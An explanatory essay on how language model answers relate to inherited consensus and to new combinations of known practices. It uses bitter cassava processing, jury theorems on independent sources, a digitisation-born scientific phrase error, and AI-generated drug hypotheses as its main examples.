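# Inherited consensus and new combinations in language model answers

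## How customs are filtered and how a model produces text

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People now ask it questions they would once have taken to a relative, a handbook or a search engine. Some of its answers restate inherited consensus, meaning practices that many people follow and that several independent sources describe in the training text (the documents from which the model learned). Other answers are new combinations, which join known parts in a way that the training text does not contain and that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has tried. The consequences of following a custom may have weeded out its worst versions over generations. A new combination has not been filtered in this way, though somebody may have proved or tested it by other means.

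### How a practice improves without anyone understanding it

Cultural evolution is the change in socially learned habits and tools over time, which researchers usually divide into variation, transmission and selection. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define variation as the existence of different versions of a trait within a population, transmission as the passing of a trait from one person to another through observation or teaching, and selection as the process by which some versions become more common because people adopt them at different rates. If people tend to copy whoever is doing well, good versions spread and bad ones disappear, even if nobody knows why the good ones work. Filtering is the disappearance of harmful or useless versions. A practice has a selection history when people have kept, copied or dropped versions of it over time partly because of their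 effects.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, tested whether copying alone can do this. They put 450 people into chains of five. Each person had five tries at setting four sliders, and each setting paid some amount of money. Everyone after the first in a chain could look up the two most recent settings and what they had paid. In one version, the researchers assigned the payoffs at random, so players had no pattern to understand and couldn't use a good setting to predict what the settings next to it would pay. Average payoffs still rose by about 1.3 pence per generation.

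A little arithmetic makes this less mysterious. Suppose every try is an independent draw, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a chain never loses its best one. The expected best of *n* draws is *n*/(*n* + 1). One person with five tries can expect a best of about 0.83, and five people with twenty-five tries between them about 0.96. (Real chains leak, since a participant can gamble away a good setting.)

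Understanding did help. In two other versions the payoffs followed the physics of a wheel rolling down a track, and players there earned more. Part of this was luck, because people like symmetrical settings and symmetrical wheels happen to roll. So the researchers ran a second experiment, with 450 new people and a lopsided wheel on which symmetry was no longer an advantage. Players still earned more, though they seem to have made most of that gain in the first three generations. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin had made a related point about an earlier wheel study, that imperfect understanding is still some understanding and learners do not tinker at random. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on field research among Hadza hunters in Tanzania, similarly concludes that sophisticated technology,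 in this case their bows, can develop without complete causal understanding.

### Bitter cassava

The preparation of bitter cassava is the standard example of a custom that works for reasons its followers cannot see. Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root from the Americas. More than 600 million people rely on its bitter varieties as their main staple, according to *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*. These varieties contain cyanogens, compounds that release cyanide. Badly prepared roots can cause vomiting and dizziness within hours, or goitre and nerve damage over years.

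The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints part of a book chapter in which Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon deal with this. Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day. Henrich imagines a mother who decides to simplify it. She would sensibly guess that the point is to remove the bitterness, and would find that much less work achieves that. Her family would feel fine and she would have more time for her children, but years or decades later they would begin to fall ill. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that the people who carry it out cannot easily work out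 what each step is for.

That mother is hypothetical, but real people have lost or shortened the procedure. Portuguese ships took cassava to West Africa at the start of the seventeenth century without the American processing methods. Henrich, quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *tradition is smarter than you are*, reports that chronic cyanide poisoning remains a serious health problem in Africa, although some groups there have developed effective methods of their own.

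In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling studied people who had a good method but began to rush it. In 1989 they compared villages in two regions of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Women in Bas-Zaire soaked their cassava roots for at least four nights, which they considered the absolute minimum. In Bandundu, a new highway to the capital opened in 1975, traders arrived with lorries, and women in need of quick cash cut the soaking to two nights or even one. The Bandundu villages had konzo, a disease that abruptly and permanently paralyses both legs, while Bas-Zaire had no reported outbreaks.

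The researchers then asked two local women to prepare roots by three of the shortened methods and measured what remained in the flour. The averages were 26, 115 and 185 milligrams of cyanide equivalents per kilogram, and the safe level is 10. The roots soaked longest produced the worst flour, contrary to what common sense would predict, because the effect of soaking depends on the pounding and drying that follow. Banea and colleagues suggest that the health advice for areas such as Bandundu may be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods."

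The comparison between the regions is only suggestive, because Bas-Zaire was also less poor and had more varied farming. In *Konzo*, a review of research on the disease, Nzwalo and Cliff (2011) link it to underprocessed cassava combined with a diet short of protein, usually during food shortages. They add that the evidence on cyanide comes mainly from ecological studies, which compare communities, and that how the nerve damage happens is still unknown. They count 6,788 reported cases up to 2009 and mention an unofficial estimate of at least 100,000.

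Henrich's account also relies heavily on faith, with people keeping the steps because they trust their elders. Faith probably explains less than he suggests. Women in Bandundu knew that short-soaked roots caused sickness within hours, and took the risk because they were poor. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, point out that the Tukanoans' laborious early steps have benefits anyone can notice, because they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate illness. The remaining step, a two-day rest, takes time but little effort. When Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist who did most of the original research, whether the rest affected the food, she said it makes the bread more sourdough-like, with a texture that people prefer. (They grant that the Tukanoans may have come to like the taste because of the custom.) Something similar may sustain the long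 soak in Bas-Zaire, where the daily dish, chikwangue, needs soft, well-soaked roots, so a shortcut would spoil the food before it harmed anyone.

If that is right, much of the filtering was for taste, and safety was a side effect. A practice's selection history is evidence that some effect kept it going, but it does not by itself show which one.

A custom's popularity is not enough to show that it spread by selection. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a population in which every individual carries a trait with a value from 0 to 100, starting near 10. In one run, newcomers tend to copy whoever has the highest value. In another, they copy someone at random, but their copying errors tend upward, much as people reshape a story or a remedy into the form they find most natural. The second run involves no selection, yet both populations climb to the top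 of the scale, so the rising curve alone does not show which process caused it. Harmful customs also survive. Kirkus Reviews' *SICK SOCIETIES*, a review of a book by the anthropologist Robert Edgerton, mentions food taboos that result in poor diets, and Mesoudi cites the argument that blood-letting became a common medical practice because the idea is psychologically attractive. Henrich reports that in some places the local way of processing cassava increases its cyanogen content.

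### How a language model produces an answer

A language model learns from text, so the filtering of customs affects it only to the extent that people wrote down the results. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training searches for the weights θ that maximise the sum of log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*w*<sub>t</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>t−1</sub>) over the whole text, where *w*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*. This gives the model a learned distribution, which estimates how likely each continuation of any given beginning is.

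A model answers a question by drawing from that distribution. After the words "leave the dough to", it might give "rise" a probability of 0.7 and "rest" 0.2, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are made up). The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Cosma Shalizi, signing as CRS, 2025) describes a prompt as a condition and the output as a sample from the text likely to follow it.

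Most prompts of any length are new, and a table that listed what had followed each exact sequence of words would have no entry for them. What rescues the model is smoothing. It treats different-looking contexts as similar and lets each borrow from the others. A simple textbook smoother shows the idea:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *K*(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>) · [*y*<sub>i</sub> = *y*] / Σ<sub>i</sub> *K*(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>)

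Here *x* is the prompt, each *x*<sub>i</sub> is a passage in the training text, *y*<sub>i</sub> is what followed that passage, and the square bracket equals 1 if *y*<sub>i</sub> is the continuation *y* and 0 otherwise. *K* measures similarity, so a passage that closely resembles the prompt counts for a lot and an unrelated one for almost nothing. A language model compresses its passages into its weights rather than storing them and looking them up in this way. A component called attention, which CRS describes as a form of kernel smoothing, helps determine which contexts count as alike.

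Because of smoothing, a model can give a sensible answer to somebody who asks how to cook chickpeas in a mountain hut with one small pot, even if no document covers the case, by drawing on text about chickpeas, altitude and camp cooking. Brinkmann and colleagues give a visual example of the same ability to combine things, in which OpenAI's image generator DALL·E produced a picture from the phrase "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". Smoothing also determines which differences a model will ignore, as CRS notes. This is harmless for most questions, but it would matter a good deal if a model pooled recipes for bitter cassava with recipes for the milder varieties, which people usually just boil.

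After training a model on text, developers adjust its behaviour in post-training. In one common method, people rate sample answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the result instead. CRS describes the aim as learning a distribution that deliberately differs from that of the training text. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, says that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, with the greatest progress in areas such as mathematics, programming and the natural sciences. That progress is hard to reconcile with CRS's stronger claim that these models do not reason or plan at all, but the account of sampling and smoothing does not depend on that claim.

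Rating is also a kind of selection, as Brinkmann and colleagues note. They warn that adapting models to human feedback could help spread highly believable myths. Someone who rates an answer about preparing cassava judges the text without having to eat cassava prepared that way.

### A cook's two answers

In an invented example, a cook with a sack of bitter cassava asks a language model how to prepare it. The model has no web search, so it answers from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can produce from its trained weights without consulting a document. It gives a customary method: several nights of soaking, then pounding, full drying and cooking, much as villagers, agronomists and health workers have described it many times. The cook then asks for a quicker version with different steps, and the model produces one. The specific steps don't matter here. Each appears in some recipe, though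 not necessarily one for cassava. Perhaps nobody has ever combined them in that order, or perhaps someone has but never recorded the result.

Both answers come in the same tidy paragraphs and confident voice. The wording doesn't show that generations of people have eaten food prepared by the first method, while the second is a series of steps the model has just put together. Strictly speaking, the model sampled both answers. The example assumes that the model neither refuses the second request nor adds a warning, though a real model might well do either.

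The quicker method could still be a good one. Nzwalo and Cliff describe the "wetting method", a recent treatment for cassava flour that substantially lowers its cyanide content and that rural communities in Mozambique and Tanzania have tried and accepted. Someone had to devise that method, and then someone had to measure the cyanide in the flour. The cook has only the text of the two answers. Should the cook trust them differently because one has a selection history and the other, as far as anyone knows, has none? If so, can the cook, the model, or a researcher who can search the training text tell which is which?

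## What makes an answer inherited consensus

The cook's first answer, with its several nights of soaking, counts as inherited consensus if its content recurs in the training text, if it recurs through independent lines (chains of sources that don't share an origin), and if people have acted on it and lived with the consequences. An answer can meet all three conditions and still be wrong, but each condition excludes something that a reader could mistake for a custom.

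### Recurrence in the training text

Recurrence concerns content, so a health leaflet and an agronomy paper may have hardly a phrase in common and still count as describing the same way of soaking cassava. In verbatim copying, a model reproduces a passage word for word, and the passage may have a single author. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted exact copies of sentences from novels in two large collections of training text. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the mix used to train the OLMo models and about ten times in the Pile. Because Herman Melville wrote every copy, they are evidence that people keep reprinting the book, but they add no support to its claims about whales.

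Counting how often a claim appears is harder than counting copies of a text. To find out how often a model had seen a fact in Wikipedia, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counted every sentence that contained both the subject and the object of the fact, even if the sentence did not state the relation between them. A similar count for cassava would include "nobody here soaks cassava for four nights any more" as support for soaking it for four nights.

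The result also depends on which training text is counted. Across 747 sentences, *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the two collections (1 would mean the same order from rarest to most common, and 0 no relation). Developers add to the differences when they prepare training text. They generally prefer variety to repetition but sometimes repeat high-quality documents to give them more weight, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). They also remove duplicates, but Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) note in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that some remain even after aggressive deduplication. So the frequency of a piece of advice in the training text can differ a lot from its frequency on the web, and both can differ from the number of people who follow it.

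A view that recurs in a model's answers may not be widely held. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, point out that tens of thousands of people rate sample answers for developers, and post-training on those ratings can give a model a house style. If a model ends every answer about food with a suggestion to consult a professional, its users may conclude that everybody gives that advice, when the raters may simply have liked it. Similarly, getting the same reply from one model a hundred times reveals very little about how many people hold the view, because all the replies are samples from one distribution.

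### Many minds, or one mind copied

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, thought that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages" than on their own private reason. A mathematical version of his argument treats everyone who ever kept a tradition as having voted for it, and then applies a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Two American legal scholars, Vermeule (2007) in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason* and Sunstein (2008) in *Due Process Traditionalism*, examine this version to ask whether judges should defer to tradition, and both are largely sceptical.

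The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the exact conditions. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Then the chance that the majority is right grows with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For an odd number *n* of members, it is

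*P*(majority right) = Σ<sub>k=(n+1)/2</sub><sup>n</sup> C(*n*, *k*) · *p*<sup>k</sup> · (1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup>

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*.

If each judge is right 60% of the time, three judges reach a correct majority about 65% of the time, eleven about 75%, and 101 about 98%. On average, 60.6 of the 101 judges are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct judges is roughly two standard deviations or more below average.

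If a hundred of these judges copy the first one, all 101 votes agree, but they are still right only 60% of the time. In Vermeule's own version, nine of ten voters defer to a leader, so only one vote counts.

Training text usually lies between these extremes. Suppose 101 passages each recommend one of two ways to prepare a food, and each original writer had a 60% chance of picking the better one.

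| How the 101 passages arose | Independent lines | Chance that most passages are right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 writers judged for themselves | 101 | 98% |
| Five writers, each copied about twenty times | 5 | 68% |
| One writer copied until there were 51 passages, and 50 others who judged for themselves | 51 | 60% |
| One writer, copied a hundred times | 1 | 60% |

In the third row, one writer with enough copies outvotes fifty people who each thought about the question. Tracing the copies and counting each writer once would leave 51 independent judges, whose majority is right about 93% of the time. The text contains the information needed to do this, but counting passages discards it.

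The same mistake occurs on a small scale when a language model combines reports that share a source. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) study it in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using simulated reports that are each right 65% of the time. If the two possible answers are equally likely at first, two independent reports that agree raise the probability of their answer to about 78%. If the second report repeats the first, the probability should stay at 65%.

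Sunstein stresses that, by the same theorem, larger groups are more likely to reach the wrong answer when most of their members are more likely to be wrong than right. If 101 independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 2% of the time. Condorcet himself attributed such cases to prejudice.

Even people who never copy each other are rarely independent in the theorem's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that push many judgements the same way, including shared evidence, language, concepts and methodology. Two agronomists on different continents may have learned from the same textbook. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and separate origins are only the minimum. Vermeule adds that the voters must have been answering the same question. A hundred web pages that recommend only boiling cassava may all be right about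 the mild varieties, but they don't count as votes on whether boiling is enough for the bitter ones.

Training does more than count how often each answer appears. The experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) used training text in which each problem appeared exactly twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that only tracked frequency would score 50%. A model with 86 million weights, tiny by current standards, scored 59% when the errors were random, while even smaller models did no better than chance. A likely reason is that correct answers follow a pattern and random errors do not. In a further test on larger models, the wrong answers followed a rule that a model could learn. The correct answer's share, measured against a whole family of possible wrong answers, fell from five points above chance to seven below, although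 the models still gave it more weight than the particular wrong answer in the training text. So training may filter out scattered mistakes better than popular misconceptions, which are mistakes that many people make in the same way.

Models partly discount copies that appear next to each other in a prompt. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models give exact repetitions much less weight than separate messages. One test in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) used a prompt in which a civil registry contradicted a social media user whose table appeared twice. Instructing Google's Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition made them favor the repeated source less, but did not fully restore their original ranking of sources. In training data, copies are scattered among billions of other passages, usually reworded and unlabeled, which presumably makes them harder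 to discount.

### People who acted on it

Someone who keeps a custom because many others have kept it adds no judgement of their own, so the custom's popularity becomes weaker evidence as more people reason this way. Vermeule calls this the Burkean paradox. In the extreme case, an informational cascade, a few early guesses determine what everyone afterwards does. If Tukanoan cooks follow the steps of their cassava procedure out of trust in their elders, as Henrich believes, then generations of cooks have contributed only a few independent judgements about it.

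Repeated copying still amounts to many trials. A mother who copies her elders' cooking exactly contributes no opinion, but her family eats the result, and if it is bad, she or her neighbours may change something. Sunstein distinguishes Burke's argument, which concerns numbers, from that of the economist Friedrich Hayek, which concerns time and holds that a tradition that has survived is likely to serve some useful function. Hayek's argument can work without independent thinkers, much as the players with random payoffs in Saral and colleagues' experiment improved without understanding anything. But it does require the consequences to have some influence on what people copy next.

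Beliefs often become popular for reasons other than whether they work. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes beliefs that people tend to hold together. For example, Americans who accept that humans are changing the climate also tend to favour gun regulation, though neither opinion implies the other. Jansson argues that language models owe part of their success to capturing such associations. But a view that people hold because it fits their other views has not been tested for whether it works.

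Practices can persist for similar reasons. Jansson's examples include incompatible railway gauges in neighbouring countries and the QWERTY keyboard, which outlasted attempts to replace it with more efficient designs because so many people had learned to type on it. Millions of people have used them daily for decades, so the third condition seems to hold, but the consequences did little to change the practices because switching took too much money or effort.

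How well consequences correct a practice depends on who feels them and when. In Sunstein's example, if a supposed cure for the common cold doesn't work, people find out and stop buying it. He adds that reputational pressure can keep a practice going even when many people privately know better. Harm that appears slowly, as with cassava, also makes correction harder.

### What gets lost between a practice and an answer

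A practice must pass through several stages before it can affect a model's answer, and the first is being written down. CRS observes that culture passes between minds only through some external form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, and that people deeply immersed in a tradition may never consciously articulate many of its formulas. A cook may know by touch when a root has soaked long enough, while a visitor recording the method writes down the number of nights. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, review evidence that people learn about the world largely through bodily experience, and that comparisons between cultures become richer when researchers study the images people produce as well as their words. Many newer models also learn from images and video, though Guilbeault and colleagues think they handle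 these quite differently from people. Researchers still disagree about whether a system that learns mainly from text can connect its words to the things they describe.

Practices that people teach by speech, or in a language that few of them write, may leave no text, or only text by outsiders. Generations of women carried out the Tukanoan procedure, for example, but almost all the English text about it, including both Henrich's account and his critics', relies on the research of one anthropologist, Darna Dufour. *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory* (Vermeule, 2009) lists "epistemic bottlenecks" among the ways the benefits of many minds get diluted or lost, and a single ethnographer, however careful, is such a bottleneck.

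The next stage is getting written sources onto the web. Somebody has to digitise a book or field report, and scanning adds errors. Other sites can then copy the text, so a practice with one written source may appear to have fifty. After that, developers choose what goes into the training text. Removing duplicates corrects some of this false recurrence, but it compares wording, so a paraphrased copy can survive, and two people's separate descriptions of the same method may be counted as one if they use the same words.

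The last stage, from training text to answer, tends to remove local conditions. Farrell and colleagues call large models lossy summaries, like compressed images that drop fine detail, and expect them to be most accurate about situations that are common in the training text. The four nights of soaking in Bas-Zaire went with a particular way of pounding and drying. Texts about other places give other times, and a model that pools them might recommend "two to four nights" followed by whichever drying method is mentioned most. People have used each part of that answer, but it may be that no village has ever used them together, in which case the answer is a new combination that looks like a custom.

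### A phrase with no practice behind it

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows that text can spread without describing anything scientists do. Scanning electron microscopes are common, but there is no vegetative kind. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two unrelated accidents.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" comes from two accidents. In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in double columns, and the software that later digitised them read across the gap, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. The second accident was in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, which used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, apparently because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

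According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist who goes by a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a published paper and commented on it in November 2022. The chemist told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent research. Magazinov found more cases and proposed the column explanation. By April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues could find 22 papers containing the phrase. Springer Nature had retracted one of them, and the publisher MDPI had changed the words in another to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, although the paper in question was about cellulose made by bacteria, but later issued a correction.

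Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had absorbed the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, the newest models they mention. In one test of GPT-3.5, the seventeen most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training text and concluded that the phrase most probably entered through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

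The completions are good evidence that the models had learned the phrase. They are weaker evidence that a model would produce it unprompted, since the snippets came from the papers where the error began. The evidence that models then spread the phrase is weaker still. It became more common in the 2020s, which is consistent with this, and Magazinov suspects that it got into fraudulent papers through machine-generated text. But the 2017 and 2019 papers predate GPT-3, and nobody quoted in either account shows that a model wrote any particular later paper.

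The phrase "vegetative electron microscope" does well on the first two conditions. It recurs, and it has two independent lines because a scanner and a translation error produced it separately. It fails the third. Anyone who tried to book time on such a microscope would have discovered the mistake, but authors, reviewers and editors only had to read the words, and apparently many of them did not read closely.

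### Hard cases

A widely repeated medical myth is harder to classify, because people do act on it. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found that leading language models endorsed myths about autism, such as the beliefs that autistic people lack empathy or cannot form relationships, significantly more often than human respondents did. These myths recur in many texts, partly no doubt through copying. They also have consequences, and the same study mentions discrimination, inadequate services and missed diagnoses, particularly among women and minorities. But those consequences fall on autistic people and their families, while the people who repeat the myths feel little of them and have little reason to stop. The myths are a consensus in the ordinary sense, but their popularity is poor evidence for them because their spread never depended on the agreement of the people they harm. The models'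 rate of agreement suggests that training on vast amounts of text did not filter them out.

Outdated advice can meet all three conditions and still be dangerous. Jansson mentions that Swedes drove on the left until 1967. Swedish handbooks from before the change would have told them to, generations of drivers had followed the rule, and ignoring it had immediate consequences. The rule was correct until everyone changed sides, but anyone who follows it in Sweden now risks a collision. Sunstein illustrates the general point with an imagined law of 2050 that limits families to three children. He argues that a tradition of leaving couples free to choose supports only the claim that they should have been free under the circumstances before then. Vermeule describes the environment as a moving target that a slowly improving tradition may never catch.

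A withdrawn medical guideline causes the same problem less visibly. The old leaflets stay online and may outnumber the correction for years. Counting independent lines of support is misleading here, because all of them date from before the evidence changed. An answer that repeats inherited consensus needs to say when and where that consensus held, but these are among the details it most easily omits.

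The opposite case is advice that is sound but recent, such as the wetting method for cassava flour. In training text from its early years, it would have looked marginal next to soaking. By the three conditions it was barely inherited consensus, since few sources described it and few people had lived with the results for long. But someone had measured the poison directly, which generations of cooks using the older methods could never do.

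## What makes an answer a new combination or an extrapolation

The cook's quicker cassava method could be new to the cook, new to the training text, or new to the world. Much of what people learn from a model is new only to them. A practice can also be missing from the training text and still be common somewhere, as the Tukanoan procedure would be if no anthropologist had described it. Newness to the world is the hardest to establish, because people may have used the idea without writing it down, or tried it, failed and said nothing.

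Researchers therefore use a weaker test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) describes a Google system that proposes research hypotheses. It has several agents, all copies of the Gemini language model with different instructions. One searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, another criticises them, a third ranks them in a tournament of simulated debates, and a fourth revises them. The researchers asked biomedical experts to rate the novelty of the hypotheses from 1 to 5, with the top marks for those that, as far as the expert knew, nobody had published in any form. The system averaged 3.64 across eleven research questions.

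This measures novelty against one specialist's memory. The system's literature search has other gaps, since it relies on open-access papers and rarely finds failed experiments. Laboratories may have already tried and abandoned a combination that looks untried. A result that looks new may also have already been published in a journal that nobody checked, as happened with some AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

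### Old practices in new sentences

The wording of almost every long sentence is new. If a writer has ten reasonable choices for each of twenty words, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sentences, while three billion documents of a thousand sentences each contain only 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> sentences. When a model tells the cook to soak the roots for four nights, the exact sentence may be new, but the practice is still inherited consensus.

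An answer can also be new in what it claims. For example, many documents discuss soaking and drying, but perhaps none states that short-soaked roots are safe if the cook dries them for twice as long. That claim could well be false. A procedure is new if it contains a step that no existing method has. A combination of procedures is new if each step is familiar but nobody has used the steps together, as in the pooled recipe that takes its soaking time from one region and its drying method from another.

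An answer can apply advice to a new situation even when it repeats the advice word for word. Suppose a model copies the instruction "soak the roots for four nights" from a leaflet for a warm lowland district and gives it to a cook in the cold highlands. Soaking works largely through fermentation, which cold slows down, so four nights may be too short. A search of the training text would find the instruction but would not show that nobody had followed it at that temperature.

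### Combining, extrapolating and fitting

A new combination joins parts that people already know. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for sets of drugs that might work together against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and tested seven of its suggestions on two leukaemia cell lines. In one line, most of the sets were synergistic, meaning that the drugs together did more than their separate effects would predict. In the other, some sets were synergistic and others were antagonistic, meaning that the drugs weakened each other's effects. Knowing the individual drugs, and even how a set behaved in one line, was not enough to predict how it would behave in the other.

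Extrapolation takes a known practice outside the conditions in which people have used it. The same researchers asked the system for drugs that nobody had yet tried against this leukaemia, and one suggestion was KIRA6, which blocks a protein called IRE1α. Other scientists had already explored blocking IRE1α in this disease, though not with KIRA6, and the system's own review rated the idea moderately novel. The researchers measured the concentration needed to halve cell viability (a lower concentration means a stronger effect) in four leukaemia lines and one non-leukaemia control line.

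| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

The extrapolation succeeded impressively in the first cell line and barely in the second. In the last two, a dose strong enough to hurt the cancer would have hurt the control cells first. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls such hypotheses largely straightforward, since each is a claim that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. That seems fair, but a straightforward hypothesis can still fail, as this one did in two of the four cell lines.

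Fitting a custom to one person's situation fills in details that the custom leaves open. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application and in effect draws on thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. The name, employer and job differ each time, but the conventional letter has a place for them. Cutting a soup recipe from four portions to three is the same kind of change.

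Whether an answer fits a custom to a new case or extrapolates from it depends on which conditions the custom relies on, and often nobody knows. Soaking twice as many cassava roots in two pots is fitting, but soaking a tonne of them in a concrete tank might be extrapolation, because the size of the container could affect the fermentation. People who follow a procedure without knowing how it works can't say which of its circumstances matter, so they have no particular reason to write them down.

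In medical advice, an extrapolation can easily look like an established treatment fitted to a patient. Binimetinib is approved for melanoma, a skin cancer. When Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a detailed set of clinical variables, it suggested that the drug might suit frail leukaemia patients who had already been through many treatments, because the body processes binimetinib by a route that avoids a common clash with antifungal medicines. But binimetinib is not an established therapy for this leukaemia, and the same researchers mention an earlier trial in which the drug, given alone, had limited effect in heavily treated patients whose cancer carried a particular mutation.

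### How many combinations have no record

A rough count suggests that a specific request will often have no precedent for a model to restate. Take ten thousand practices, such as ways of preparing food, treating illness or growing crops. The number of ways to choose three of them is

C(10,000, 3) = (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998) / 6 ≈ 167 billion.

If each of three billion documents recorded a different triple, they would cover about 1.8% of all triples. Real documents often repeat popular combinations, so they would cover less. Coverage depends far more on the number of parts in a combination than on the number of documents. The same documents could record each of the roughly 50 million pairs sixty times, but they would cover less than a thousandth of one percent of the roughly 416 trillion sets of four.

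This argument depends heavily on the assumption of one triple per document. A document that describes ten practices carried out together records 120 triples, and three billion such documents could in principle cover every triple twice. A page that only mentions ten practices doesn't count, because its author may not know of anyone who used them together. The argument is therefore strongest for combinations from distant fields, and weaker within a field whose documents describe long procedures in full.

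A bigger problem is that most triples don't interact. Perhaps nobody has ever described a person who soaked cassava for four nights, wore a straw hat and kept bees, and nobody needs to. Let *f* be some effect of interest, say the amount of cyanide left in the flour, and let *f*(*ABC*) be its value when someone follows practices *A*, *B* and *C* together. The three-way interaction is

*f*(*ABC*) − *f*(*AB*) − *f*(*AC*) − *f*(*BC*) + *f*(*A*) + *f*(*B*) + *f*(*C*) − *f*(∅)

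where ∅ means following none of them. If this comes to zero, the effects of the single practices and the pairs predict the effect of the triple exactly. Pairs are few enough to be on record, so the missing record of the triple costs nothing.

If one triple in ten thousand interacts, about 17 million triples matter. If documents covered those at the same 1.8% rate, more than 16 million would have no record. Coverage is probably better than that, because people write more about surprising results than dull ones, at least when the surprise comes quickly enough to notice.

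However, a model's answers are not random draws from the 167 billion combinations, because some requests pick out the combinations most likely to interact. A cook who asks for a faster way to prepare cassava gets steps that all act on the same root, and the effect of soaking depends on how the cook then pounds and dries it. A patient who asks about three drugs will take all three into the same body. There are too many drug combinations for any laboratory to test. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs for one of its tasks, and a list of that length allows about two billion triples.

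### Retrieval and synthesis, or discovery

If most specific combinations are unrecorded, a model answering specific requests must often produce something no source contains. People disagree about how much credit models deserve for this. Farrell and colleagues group large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to think of models as intelligent agents, much as it would be to think of a library catalogue that way.

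Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, has since put the view more bluntly. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) argues that generative AI is information retrieval and synthesis and that it generates text from formulas. A formula here is a pattern with slots to fill, like the stock phrases of oral poets or the plots of folktales, and Shalizi cites classic studies of both. He concludes that, since formulas are traditions, generative AI is mechanised tradition. He doesn't mean this as an insult, because he thinks much of human culture is formulaic too, and that this is fine.

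Shalizi also quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, from intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored up. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which people made through successive acts of intelligence and everyone since has used without repeating the effort. In these terms, the dispute is about whether a model only makes the store easier to use or can also add to it.

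Kohli (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes the second view and describes AI systems that generate new hypotheses. The strongest evidence for this view comes from mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 proved statements that had been open for years. The systems could not have retrieved those proofs, because no document contained them.

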